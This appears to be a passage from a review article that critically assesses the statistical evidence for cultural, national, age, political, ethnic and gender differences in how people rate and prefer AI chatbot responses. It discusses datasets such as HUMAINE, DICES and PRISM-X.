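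These figures can't show that the countries differ, because each group judged only a model trained for its own country. The trained models were also very similar. Agarwal and colleagues placed them on the nine dimensions of GLOBE, an older study of cultural values among middle managers, and found that the spread between the models was only about 18% of the spread between the real country profiles. Perhaps the training moved every model in a similar direction, away from Llama's usual answers, and evaluators in each country approved of that common shift. Asking Brazilians to judge the model trained for India would test this.

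The question itself is another limitation, because an evaluator who says that an answer is typical of India is reporting a belief about other Indians. Across the study's two comparisons, 52 of the 68 Indian evaluators were under 30 and 53 were men. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japanese society values harmony, but that they personally cared more about individual expression. Agarwal and colleagues did ask which answer better fitted the evaluators' own values, which is much closer to a preference, but they left those judgments out of the analysis because they considered the sample too small to estimate a population's values.

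### Offensive comments and the morals of stories

Two other cross-national projects are often relevant to this debate, although neither asked people to choose between AI responses. In *D3CODE* (2024), 4,309 participants from 21 countries rated how offensive they found social media comments. Its groups are unusually even, with 516 to 554 people in each of eight regions, which is enough to detect a *d* of about 0.17 between two regions. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (2023), a study of the same participants, reports substantial differences between regions and links them to individual moral concerns, such as care and purity.

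These data provide weaker support for claims about single countries. Most countries have at least 100 participants, but South Korea and Qatar have fewer. With 100 participants in each group, the minimum detectable *d* is 0.40.

The regional groups also differ in age and gender. In sub-Saharan Africa, 60% of participants were in the youngest age band and 58% were men. In Oceania, the figures were 31% and 39%. If young people everywhere rated comments ten points less offensive than older people did, the age difference alone would create a gap of about three points between these two regions. An analyst can correct for this because the dataset records age and gender.

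Quality control could instead hide a real difference. Each person rated 40 items, including five that the researchers considered inoffensive, and they excluded anyone who got even one of these five wrong. Someone who misreads one item in twenty would fail this test about 23% of the time. More importantly, if people in one region are quicker to take offence, the rule removes more of them. But the researchers aimed for comments that would provoke disagreement, so the regional gaps are probably wider than they would be for a random selection.

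The regional differences in offensiveness ratings are probably real, given the size of the groups, and they would matter to a company that filters content in several regions. But such ratings can also differ because people use the scale differently, and a person who finds a comment more offensive may still want the same chatbot answer as everyone else.

The second project is much smaller. For *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked 588 people on Prolific to read a short plot summary of a novel and write the moral of the story. There were 14 novels and 14 pairings of a language with a country, and each novel had three morals from each pairing. The researchers measured how similar the morals were in meaning. Morals for the same story from different languages had an average similarity of 0.42, and those from the same language were only 0.011 more similar (*p* = 0.054).

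That difference is tiny, and the *p*-value probably makes it look more certain than it is. Each novel has 42 morals, which form 861 pairs, 42 of them in the same language. A single unusual moral affects 41 pairs. The statistical model accounts for variation between stories, languages and measures of similarity, but not between the people who wrote the morals.

A follow-up survey comes closer to measuring a preference. Readers in the same 14 groups chose between pairs of morals for five stories, giving more than 2,100 judgments. They slightly favoured morals written by people from their own language and region. They also preferred morals written by GPT-4o to those written by humans, including humans from their own culture. Wu and Piper acknowledge that their sample is too small to detect subtle cultural effects and caution against general conclusions about cultures. Any effect of culture on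 these choices appears small compared with the appeal of polished writing.

### Whether country is a fair stand-in for culture

All of these studies use a country or a group of countries to represent a culture. How much that matters depends on the claim. A company that releases different versions of its chatbot in France and Brazil needs to know what people in each country prefer, and the reasons for a difference are secondary. A researcher who writes that collectivist cultures prefer a certain kind of answer is claiming that collectivism causes the preference, and nationality is only a rough indicator of collectivism.

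Country is an especially rough proxy for culture when the country is large and varied. The 68 Indian evaluators in PLURAL reported 12 languages between them, and their average may not describe any community within the group. Migration also complicates grouping by country. About one in eight of PRISM's participants said they lived outside their country of birth, so an analyst has to decide whether to group someone born in Nigeria who lives in London with Nigerian or British participants. Kirk and colleagues grouped raters by birthplace, while Wu and Piper selected participants by current location and fluency.

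People from one country may also disagree about its customs. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) recruited 200 people from Brazil, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States and collected 4,098 judgments of 63 social dilemmas. Each dilemma was a choice between following a local custom and acting on a personal preference, such as whether to wait for the host at dinner or start eating while the food was hot. The country where a dilemma was set predicted participants' judgments better than their own country did. Participants agreed with one another least about dilemmas set in their own country.

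Borah and colleagues interpret the low agreement as a sign of pluralism within cultures, which is plausible, since people know the exceptions to their own customs. But they measured agreement as the share of people who chose the more popular option, which tends to be higher in smaller groups. If everyone chose at random between two options, that share would average 75% in groups of three and about 62% in groups of ten. Agreement would therefore look lower for scenes in people's own countries if more people judged those scenes. The study also has only about 40 people per country, enough to detect a difference of roughly *d* = 0.6 between two countries.

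For a claim about cultures in general, the number of countries matters as well as the number of people. Suppose researchers want to show that people in more traditional societies like a chatbot's default answers less. With the YouGov survey, they would have to correlate the two across five countries, and the correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Surveying another 10,000 people in the same countries would not change that threshold, but with 20 countries it would fall to 0.44. Community Alignment covers the same five countries as the survey, while PLURAL covers 20 but has no preferences from its respondents, so no dataset yet has both enough countries and the kind of judgment needed to test the claim.

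Researchers can avoid part of the problem by measuring values directly, as the offensiveness study did with moral concerns. If an Indian and an American with the same religious commitment and the same views on authority choose alike, those values explain their choices better than nationality does, and a developer could respond to them without guessing from a user's location. If a gap remains between people with the same values, the cause may be language, experience with chatbots or something else that differs between the countries. PRISM's raters described their values in their own words, and the PLURAL respondents answered dozens of questions about theirs. Adding a short set of such questions to a survey with fixed responses, like the one YouGov ran, would let researchers make this comparison using actual preferences.

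## Claims of differences by politics, age, ethnicity and gender

The evidence for group differences is strongest for age, and most of it comes from HUMAINE. Petrova and colleagues found that model rankings changed about twice as much between age groups as between political or ethnic groups. But chance also reorders closely matched models, and the researchers did not measure how much. Most of the evidence on politics is about whether people see bias in an answer, not whether they prefer it. HUMAINE did not sample by gender, so the main claim about men and women comes from a much smaller study of American and German raters.

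### How HUMAINE turns choices into group rankings

HUMAINE's participants chose a topic and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, they picked an overall winner or declared a tie, then did the same for four narrower qualities. Of the 22 groups, or strata, ten are American and twelve are British. Each country has three age bands and four ethnic groups. The remaining groups are Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States and supporters of five parties in Britain.

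Petrova and colleagues analysed all the comparisons together. In their statistical model, each AI model *i* has a general skill, θ, and an adjustment, *u*, for each demographic group. For any one rater, the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics add up:

$$\Delta u_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}$$

The advantage of model *i* over model *j* for that rater is

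$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(\Delta u_i - \Delta u_j),$$

and the probabilities of a win for *i* and of a tie are

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta} + e^{-\eta} + \nu}.$$

This version of the Bradley-Terry model differs from the basic one by allowing for ties and including a term for the rater. The parameter ν sets how common ties are. With an advantage of 0.2 and a ν of 0.22, model *i* wins 54% of the time, ties 10% and loses 36%.

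Petrova and colleagues weighted the group adjustments to match the American and British populations for the overall ranking. They describe the weights as census data, but neither country's census records political party, so the political weights must come from another source.

The average shifts in rank were 2.8 places by age, 1.5 by politics and 1.3 by ethnicity. The most striking example is Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral. It ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among people aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and ranked first among them in both countries.

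### How many comparisons each group has

Petrova and colleagues report between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per stratum, but these counts are hard to reconcile with the study's totals. The dataset has 119,890 judgments, five for each comparison (one per quality), which makes 23,978 comparisons. If each comparison counted only towards the tournament that collected it, the 22 strata would average 1,090 comparisons, well below the reported minimum. If each one instead counted towards the rater's age, ethnic and political groups, the six age strata alone would average about 4,000, well above the reported maximum.

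Two explanations would fit the reported range, and anyone with the public file could check them. The average comparison may have counted in about two strata. Alternatively, the count may have had one entry for each model in a comparison, which would give 47,956 entries, or an average of 2,180 across the 22 strata. In that case, each tournament had only about half as many comparisons as the paper reports.

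The 4,000 figure is probably the most relevant one for the age results, because Petrova and colleagues pooled all the comparisons before fitting the model. A young Democrat's choice therefore informs the estimates for young people regardless of which tournament it came from.

The totals also imply that almost nobody took part twice, although the rules allowed it. There were 23,404 participants and 23,978 comparisons, so at most 574 comparisons can be repeats by the same person. If the participant figure counts people and not visits, the missing rater IDs make very little difference to an outside analyst here.

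### How far models move by chance

Each comparison involves two of the 28 models. If the pairing is even, each model appears about 130 to 190 times in a stratum of 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, and each of the 378 possible pairs appears five to seven times.

A model's win share is its wins plus half its ties, divided by its appearances. With a 10% tie rate, the result of one comparison between equal models has a standard deviation of 0.47. The standard error of a win share is therefore

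$$\frac{0.47}{\sqrt{130}} \approx 0.041 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{0.47}{\sqrt{190}} \approx 0.034,$$

or roughly four percentage points. If 28 models have true win shares spread evenly from 35% to 65%, neighbours are only 1.1 points apart, so chance can easily reorder them, as in PRISM's regional rankings.

The next table gives the average shift in rank that chance would cause if every group had identical preferences and the analyst ranked the models by win share in each group. The figures are approximate and assume even pairing.

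| Comparisons in the group | Appearances per model | Standard error of win share | Average shift, true shares from 35% to 65% | Average shift, true shares from 25% to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,090 | 78 | 5.4 points | 3.5 places | 2.3 places |
| 2,200 | 157 | 3.8 points | 2.6 places | 1.7 places |
| 4,000 | 286 | 2.8 points | 2.0 places | 1.3 places |

All three shifts that HUMAINE reports fall within this range or at its edge. In a simple ranking by win share, an average shift of 2.8 places would not be unusual.

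Petrova and colleagues did something better than this. Their model uses partial pooling, which pulls each group's adjustments towards zero, and pulls harder when the data are thin or the groups differ little. Suppose the true differences between groups have a standard deviation of 2 points and each estimate has a standard error of 4. An observed lead of 6 points then shrinks to

$$6 \times \frac{2^2}{2^2 + 4^2} = 1.2 \text{ points}.$$

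The statistical model also starts from the assumption that group differences are small, with a characteristic such as age changing the result between two equal models by about three percentage points. The algorithm that chose the pairings favoured matches with uncertain outcomes, so closely matched models were compared more often than under even pairing. All of this reduces the influence of chance on the rankings but does not remove it.

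The paper doesn't report how large the rank shifts would be by chance, but an analyst could estimate this from the public data by shuffling the ages among the raters within each country, refitting the model and recording the average shift, a few hundred times over. If the shuffled data rarely produced a shift as large as 2.8 places, the age result would be unlikely to be due to chance.

Without that test, ethnicity and politics provide a rough comparison. Each has eight groups across the two countries and age has six, so the age groups are larger on average and their estimates should contain less sampling error. Chance alone therefore doesn't easily explain why the shift by age is twice as large. The comparison is imperfect because the statistical model estimates separately how much to shrink the differences for each characteristic, and less shrinkage preserves more of both the noise and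 the real difference. Still, the age result is probably at least partly real. Magistral ranked lower among older people in both countries, which supports this, although it is presumably the most striking example of 28. The shifts of 1.3 and 1.5 places for ethnicity and politics could be mostly chance.

The authors all work for Prolific, which sells access to participants chosen by demographic group and so benefits if developers believe that demographics matter. This incentive is a reason to run the shuffling test, and Prolific deserves credit for releasing the data that make the test possible.

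### What the age difference could mean

Real differences in how age groups rank models may have causes other than taste. Participants chose their own topics, most often health (12.9% of conversations), sport (8.8%) and technology (8.1%), so Gemini may have done better with older people only because they asked more about subjects on which it is strong. Petrova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label every conversation by subject and type of task, so researchers should be able to compare age groups within health conversations alone. Participants also watched the replies appear in real time, and young people may have ranked slow models lower because they were less patient.

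Shifts in the middle of a ranking also matter little to someone choosing a model. Khalaf and colleagues prove that if one model at least ties with every rival in every group, choosing it best protects the worst-served group, however the models below it are ordered. The important question in HUMAINE is therefore whether young Americans really prefer Magistral to Gemini. With even pairing, their stratum would contain only about six direct comparisons of the two, which gives a win share with a standard error of 19 points. The adaptive pairing probably produced more comparisons, and the rest of the data help indirectly, but an experiment in which several hundred young Americans compared just these two models would answer the question better.

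### Why older raters declared more ties

When people chose an overall winner, the tie rate rose from 9.7% among those aged 18 to 34 to 12.5% among those aged 55 and over. The gap is between three and six standard errors, depending on which count of comparisons is right, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Petrova and colleagues interpret it as greater indecision among older people and suggest that they notice less of the qualities that separate models for young people.

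Response style is another possibility, since older people may be more willing to choose the middle option. Petrova and colleagues point out that ties on "Core Task Performance & Reasoning" rose from 32% to 39% with age, while ties on communication style stayed between 17% and 20% in every age group. This contrast may not be evidence against a general habit. If the 17% belongs to the youngest group and the 20% to the oldest, the rates rose by 22% and 18% of their starting values, which is about what a general habit would produce.

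The age groups also had different conversations, and they saw different mixes of model pairs because each stratum had its own tournament. A fairer test would show everyone the same pairs of responses, including some that are almost identical and some where one response is plainly wrong. If older people declared more ties even when one response was plainly wrong, response style would be the more likely explanation.

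The extra ties cannot explain the changes in rank, because they shrink every model's lead among older raters by about 3% without changing the order. However, the statistical model does not account for the extra ties, since it uses the same ν for every age group.

Ties are a bigger obstacle for "Trust, Ethics & Safety", one of the narrower qualities, on which participants declared a tie 65% of the time. In a stratum of 2,200 comparisons, that leaves about 770 with a winner, or 55 appearances per model. HUMAINE therefore provides little evidence about whether different groups find different models safe.

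### Combinations of characteristics

Petrova and colleagues also examined whether combinations of traits matter, such as being both Black and a supporter of Reform UK, a right-wing party. They compared the tie rate in each combination with the rate expected from adding the two separate effects. The difference, called the interaction, accounted for 7% to 50% of the variance in tie rates between combinations. They conclude that some combinations produce distinct preference patterns.

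Sampling error makes those percentages less impressive. Each combination typically had about 500 comparisons, and at that size chance alone would produce an average interaction of about 0.8 percentage points. The American averages were 0.4, 0.8 and 1.0, so chance is enough to explain them. The largest interaction in the study, 8.5 points, came from British combinations of party and ethnicity, some of which had very few comparisons. Black supporters of Reform UK provided only 26, and a tie rate based on 26 comparisons has a standard error of about 6 points. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that such small samples may have inflated the British results.

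### Seeing slant and preferring an answer

HUMAINE's conversations were mostly about everyday subjects, so its small political differences don't show how partisans react when a chatbot discusses politics. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall studied that directly. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics, or about 18 per person and 6,000 per topic. Respondents compared anonymised answers head to head and judged their partisan slant.

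Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans and Democrats largely agreed about the models' slant. On 18 of the 30 questions, respondents from both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, though Republicans thought the slant was stronger. Respondents saw about four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they saw as the most neutral.

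The sample is easily large enough to compare parties. If each party supplied 3,000 respondents, the minimum detectable *d* would be 0.07. Since the answers were anonymous, the companies' reputations cannot explain the gap. The main limit is that the researchers chose the 30 topics because they were prominent and contested, so we can infer little about the size of the party gap on requests for recipes or help with code.

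Democrats and Republicans can perceive different amounts of slant in an answer without differing in what they want. If Democrats place neutrality at −1 and Republicans at +1 on a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), an answer at −4 looks three points left of neutral to Democrats and five to Republicans. Both would still prefer an answer at zero to the one at −4.

In the essay *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports on a second round of the research, conducted in late summer 2025. Respondents rated the quality of answers that leaned Republican, leaned Democratic or had no slant. Members of each party rated answers that leaned their own way higher than members of the other party rated those same answers. But Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers without a slant.

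The party difference a preference dataset records therefore depends on the answers it offers. Raters choosing between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer would probably split by party, but if one answer was balanced, most people in both parties might choose it, and the dataset would show little or no difference.

The quality ratings have a weakness, because people who dislike an answer may call it slanted for that reason. An experiment in the original study provides better evidence because the researchers changed the instructions given to the models instead of relying on how respondents sorted the answers. When told to be neutral, the models gave answers that respondents considered less slanted and, according to Harrison, higher in quality. Polarization Research Lab notes that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans. The experiment doesn't show whether members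 of the two parties would choose differently between the neutral answer and the original one.

Perceived slant can matter even if it doesn't change which answer people prefer. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Participants who saw a short message that the chatbot was biased against their party were persuaded 28% less. A company might therefore care a great deal about perceived slant, but it measures trust and persuasion more than preference.

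The second round partly replicates the first. Respondents again saw most models as left-leaning, and Republicans again saw more of a slant than Democrats, though Democrats still perceived a slant in three of the five main models. Because the same team ran both rounds, a replication by other researchers would be useful. The large preference datasets offer little help, since PRISM did not record party, and Zhang and colleagues balanced Community Alignment's raters by age, gender and ethnicity, which are not substitutes for political affiliation.

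### American and German raters of the same responses

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of topics by giving all raters responses from one pool about gender. Each of their 1,095 raters judged five responses on five qualities. Of these raters, 563 lived in the United States and 525 in Germany, and seven did not give a country.

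The researchers report odds ratios and *p*-values for each group but no confidence intervals for the ratios, so the table gives approximate intervals calculated from the published figures. Where a *p*-value is reported only as zero, the interval uses the same group's standard error from another of the study's regressions, adjusted for scale.

| Comparison | Raters | Quality | Odds ratio | Approximate 95% interval |
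|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with women | 510 and 549 | Toxicity | 0.82 | 0.72 to 0.93 |
| Men with women | 510 and 549 | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 0.70 to 0.90 |
| Ages 51–60 with 18–30 | 94 and 485 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 0.46 to 0.77 |
| Conservatives with liberals | 208 and 587 | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 1.07 to 1.52 |
| Conservatives with liberals | 208 and 587 | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 1.06 to 1.53 |
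| Black with white raters | 138 and 748 | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 1.3 to 1.9 |
| Black with white raters | 138 and 748 | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 1.16 to 1.78 |

An odds ratio of 0.82 is a smaller difference than it sounds. If 40% of women's ratings described a set of responses as toxic, about 35% of men's would. The interval runs from 33% to 38%, so the gap could be anywhere from two to seven points. For conservatives and emotional awareness, the same calculation turns 40% among liberals into 46%, with an interval from 41% to 50%. (The paper's abstract gives the conservative figure for emotional awareness as 27.9%, but in the detailed results that number belongs to sensitivity.)

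Ali and colleagues estimated 14 demographic coefficients for each of the five qualities, so these seven significant results come from 70 tests. Chance alone would produce three or four. A Bonferroni correction requires each *p*-value to be below 0.0007, and three results clearly pass: men and stereotypical bias, Black raters and sensitivity, and the 51–60 age group and helpfulness. Both political results fail, at 0.006 and 0.01, and so does the headline result on men and toxicity, at 0.002. The correction is strict, so the results that fail may still reflect real differences, but the evidence that conservatives and liberals rate AI responses differently is weaker than the paper suggests.

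Black raters saw more sensitivity and emotional awareness in the responses, but not more toxicity or bias. A general tendency to agree with statements probably doesn't explain this, because it would have raised all of these ratings. The study allows this check on response style because it covers both good and bad qualities. PRISM's slider doesn't allow it.

However, the material was unusual. Ali and colleagues took prompts from collections designed to provoke bad behaviour and generated the responses with Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small model without safety filtering. Some responses followed an instruction to answer as a Republican voter or as someone who believes in patriarchy. If conservatives found those responses more sensitive, they may have agreed with the opinions in them, and the gap might disappear with an ordinary chatbot. Analysing the responses separately by instruction would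 show whether it does.

With about three raters per response, roughly two-thirds of the responses probably had no Black rater. Comparisons between Black and white raters therefore mostly involve different responses from the same pool. Random assignment keeps these comparisons fair on average, but using different responses adds noise that could be avoided by having more raters judge fewer responses.

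Ali and colleagues trained seven base models on feedback from either liberals or conservatives. The two versions differed in emotional awareness by 0.049 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a *p*-value of 0.010 when the results were pooled. But all seven models learned from the same liberals and conservatives, so the *p*-value reflects variation between models, not between raters. GPT-4o-mini scored the outputs, so the experiment doesn't show which version conservatives would prefer.

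The study found no significant difference between Americans and Germans on any quality. With more than 500 raters in each country, it could reliably have detected an odds ratio of about 0.81 on toxicity, or roughly a five-point gap in the earlier example. This is fairly good evidence that Americans and Germans don't differ greatly in how they judge this kind of material.

Ali and colleagues also found little effect of age. The only significant difference from the youngest group was that people aged 51 to 60 gave lower helpfulness ratings, and this did not clearly extend to the 46 raters over 60. HUMAINE, by contrast, found its largest differences between age groups. Ali and colleagues may have had too few older raters. For people aged 51 to 60, their study could reliably detect an odds ratio on toxicity only if it was below about 0.72 or above 1.39. The results may also differ because HUMAINE's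 raters chose their own topics and Ali's did not. In that case, much of the age difference would come from what people ask a chatbot about.

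## How much of the disagreement between raters group membership explains

Older and younger people may rank AI models differently on average even though most individuals in the two groups have similar tastes. A large sample makes us more certain of a small average difference but doesn't make the difference larger. With 3,000 people in each group, as in the YouGov survey, a *d* of 0.2 would be nearly eight standard errors from zero, yet knowing which group someone belongs to would barely help us predict how they rate.

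### Splitting the variance

Suppose rater *i*, who belongs to group *g*, judges item *j*. The rating is a sum of several parts:

$$y_{gij} = \mu + \alpha_g + u_i + \beta_j + \gamma_{gj} + e_{ij}$$

Here μ is the overall average, α is the distance between the group's average and μ, and *u* is the distance between this rater and their group's average. The term β reflects how well the item does with everyone, and γ is any extra gap between the groups on that item. The residual *e* covers the rater's own reaction to the item and inconsistency. If the parts are independent, their variances add up to the total variance, so each part accounts for a share of it.

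Take raters' averages first and leave the items aside. Two groups of equal size that differ by *d* each lie *d*/2 from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is *d*²/4, while the variance within them is 1. The group's share is

$$\frac{d^2/4}{1 + d^2/4} = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + 4},$$

which is 0.04/4.04, or about 1%, for a *d* of 0.2. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, the distributions overlap by 2Φ(−*d*/2), or 92%. (Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.)

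| *d* | Overlap | Variance explained | Chance that a random member of the higher group scores above a random member of the lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 1% | 56% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 6% | 64% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 14% | 71% |

Group membership explains an even smaller share of the variance in single ratings, which vary for many other reasons. In PRISM-X, lasting differences between raters accounted for about 22% of the variance in scores (the intraclass correlation), so if group membership explained 1% of those differences, it would explain about 0.2% of the total variance.

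Group membership can explain little of the disagreement between raters even when the groups differ a lot, because the share it explains also depends on the groups' sizes. If a minority that makes up 5% of raters differs from everyone else by a *d* of 0.8, membership explains only 3% of the variance between raters.

### Whether members of a group agree with one another

The most detailed evidence comes from Google's DICES project, whose raters judged whether chatbot conversations were safe. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (*GRASP*, 2023) tested whether raters agree more with members of their own group than with outsiders. Their data came from 104 American raters who all judged the same 350 conversations. They measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement between members and outsiders with a corresponding statistic. The group association index is the first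 divided by the second, so an index of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with each other.

To find out what chance would produce, the researchers shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters, left the ratings in place and recalculated the index many times. Age and gender showed no significant association on their own. Five combinations of ethnicity and gender did:

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Index |
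|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latina women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

The other five combinations had 4 to 12 raters each. After correction for multiple tests, only the index for white men and the agreement between Latina women and outsiders remained significant. Even so, the test is slightly too lenient. It counts shuffles on whichever side of the median the result falls, so chance alone would make about 10% of results significant at the nominal 5% level.

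The differences are also modest. An alpha of 0.218 means that two white men disagreed 78% as often as they would have by chance, compared with 83% for a white man and a rater outside that group. Asian women agreed with raters outside their group more than with each other, so there is little sign that they shared a view of what is safe.

Prabhakaran and colleagues ran the same analysis on the offensiveness ratings in D3CODE, the 21-country dataset. Region and age mattered more there, and many results remained significant after correction. But these differences were small too. North Americans disagreed with each other 86% as often as chance would predict, and with everyone else 89% as often.

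### What the multilevel models found

Homan and colleagues combined three rounds of DICES data, with 252 raters from the United States and India. Their published estimates imply that, in a model without demographics, about 28% of the variance in safety ratings is between raters, 32% is between conversations and 40% is residual.

They then added ethnicity, gender, age, education and the round of data collection. By the paper's measure, these explained 28% of the variance, far more than 1%. However, the estimated spread between raters did not fall when the demographics went in, as it should have if they explained much of it. (The comparison is imperfect because 44 raters had not given their ethnicity.)

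The round of data collection also contributes to the 28%, and country probably does too. In the model without interactions, a typical white man had an estimated 6% chance of calling a typical first-round conversation unsafe, and a typical South Asian man about 33%. Most of the 46 South Asian raters were presumably in India, where two of the three rounds recruited, but the model has no term for country, so it cannot separate the effect of ethnicity from that of country. The researchers concluded that ethnicity alone made no clear difference, but they based this on another version of the model, in which the ethnicity terms describe only college-educated men in the first round.

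Their main claim, that ethnicity and gender matter in combination, comes from that second version, but the evidence for it is thin. Of the seven interactions between ethnicity and gender, only the one for East Asian women has a 95% interval that excludes zero, and only narrowly (−1.46 to −0.08 on the model's scale). The data include just 24 East Asian raters of either gender. The paper also highlights South Asian women, but their interval runs from −0.14 to 1.04, which includes zero.

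Homan and colleagues also report a strong age effect, with younger raters calling more conversations unsafe. The interval around this effect is about half as wide as it should be with 252 raters. The age counts add up to 254, so two people probably reported different age groups in different rounds, and the model may be treating changes in their ratings as an effect of age.

A few people can also create a group difference in a simpler analysis. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from the 96 raters in one of these rounds. Men's answers differed from each other more than women's did, with average distances of 0.060 and 0.037, but among Americans the figures were nearly equal, at 0.031 and 0.029. The largest distance, 0.123, was between Indian men on one of the two rating platforms, which had only 12 Indian raters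 in total.

### Predicting what one person will say

Another test of demographics is how well they predict an individual's ratings. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) found that demographic and similar variables explained less than 10% of the variance in many language-annotation tasks.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested whether demographics help a model predict a person's ratings when it already has some of them. Using 111,780 toxicity judgments by 5,002 Americans, they trained a model with a separate output layer for each person. They then added layers shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to these shared layers at random. For women, the model scored 62.2 out of 100 without groups, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with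 random ones. None of the differences was significant for any of the four characteristics.

A follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025), trained Llama 3 on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, covering intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, sentiment and the safety of chatbot conversations. Giving the model a rater's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions somewhat. An arbitrary ID for the rater improved them much more, and using both was not substantially better than using the ID alone. The demographics helped mainly with raters whose profile nobody else shared. For example, only one rater of offensiveness was a Black man in his sixties with a college degree, so the model could use that description as an ID.

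Demographics barely improved predictions for people who were not in the training data. On some tasks, this may again be because the sample was too small. The training data for the safety task came from only 86 raters, and a comparison between two halves of a group that size could reliably detect only differences of about *d* = 0.6 or more. The sentiment result is better evidence because its training data came from 1,036 people.

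A test of prediction can also miss a real difference between groups. Suppose 60% of one group and 55% of another prefer response A. The best guess for a member of either group is A, so knowing a person's group does not improve the guess, even if the five-point gap is certain.

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, found demographics more useful for predicting ratings. Using data from the same toxicity project as the other 2023 study, they predicted individual ratings from the text and demographics with an average error of 0.79. Adding other survey answers reduced the error to 0.69, which was 22% better than their baseline, while adding rater IDs instead raised it to 0.85. But they cite an earlier model that reached an error of 0.61 with both demographics and IDs, so the poor result for IDs is probably due to how their model used them.

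How well demographics predict ratings also depends on the task. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a weak demographic signal in the DICES safety ratings but a strong one in ratings of politeness and of conversations between doctors and patients. No predictor can explain all of the variation, because annotators are sometimes inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four tasks.

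### What individual data add for preferences

None of these studies asked people which AI response they preferred. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) asked readers to choose between AI-written stories. In 12 of its 18 comparisons, the choices varied more between readers than between pairs of stories. But it did not divide the readers into groups, so group membership may explain none of the variation between them.

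PRISM-X is the best test so far of what a person's own preference data add. Kirk and colleagues had the 530 returning participants compare four versions of Llama without knowing which was which:

| Version | Share of first choices after one reply |
|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM, with settings learned from each person's own ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's PRISM ratings together | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
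| Original model with a written description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the pooled data. After full conversations, people rated the pooled version 4.33 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale, and the individual version 5.78 points higher. The individual data added about 1.5 points, a small but statistically significant gain.

This result fits the view that people largely want the same things, but it may also reflect how little data the model had on each person. The average PRISM rater had made only about 19 comparisons, too few to measure a person's lasting tastes well. Changing tastes are a less likely explanation, since 92% of participants agreed that the wishes they had written down two years earlier still described them.

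The experiment is a much weaker test of demographics. Some participants got a version that was given a written description of only their demographic characteristics, such as age, gender and employment. They rated it 52 on average, compared with 65 for the individually trained version. But the versions with descriptions wrote shorter replies, and people strongly favoured longer ones. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, these versions were no longer significantly less likely than the original to be someone's favourite. In the demographic version, Llama also inferred what, say, a retired woman wants instead of learning it from retired women's ratings. Training another version on each demographic group's ratings would allow a direct comparison between pooled, group and individual data.

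### When a small average difference matters

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring what individuals are like from group averages. Orlikowski and colleagues trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Robinson. If people in more traditional countries chose a chatbot's default answer less often, it would not follow that more traditional people within each country also choose it less often, because the countries may differ in many other ways. We also can't infer what a particular Indian user wants from an average gap between Indians and Americans.

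This is a good reason to prefer individual data for personalisation. Evidence from outside AI also supports using individual data. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) examined ratings of faces, artworks and jokes, and found that the main ways people's ratings differed had little to do with their demographics. It suggests that researchers may do better to describe each person by tastes inferred from their judgments than to group people by self-reported attributes.

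Group membership can predict individual preferences poorly even when group averages differ enough to affect a decision. If 60% of northerners and 50% of southerners prefer response A, region explains only 1% of the variance in their choices. But if a company with 10 million users in each region showed everyone A, it would still please a million more people in the north than in the south.

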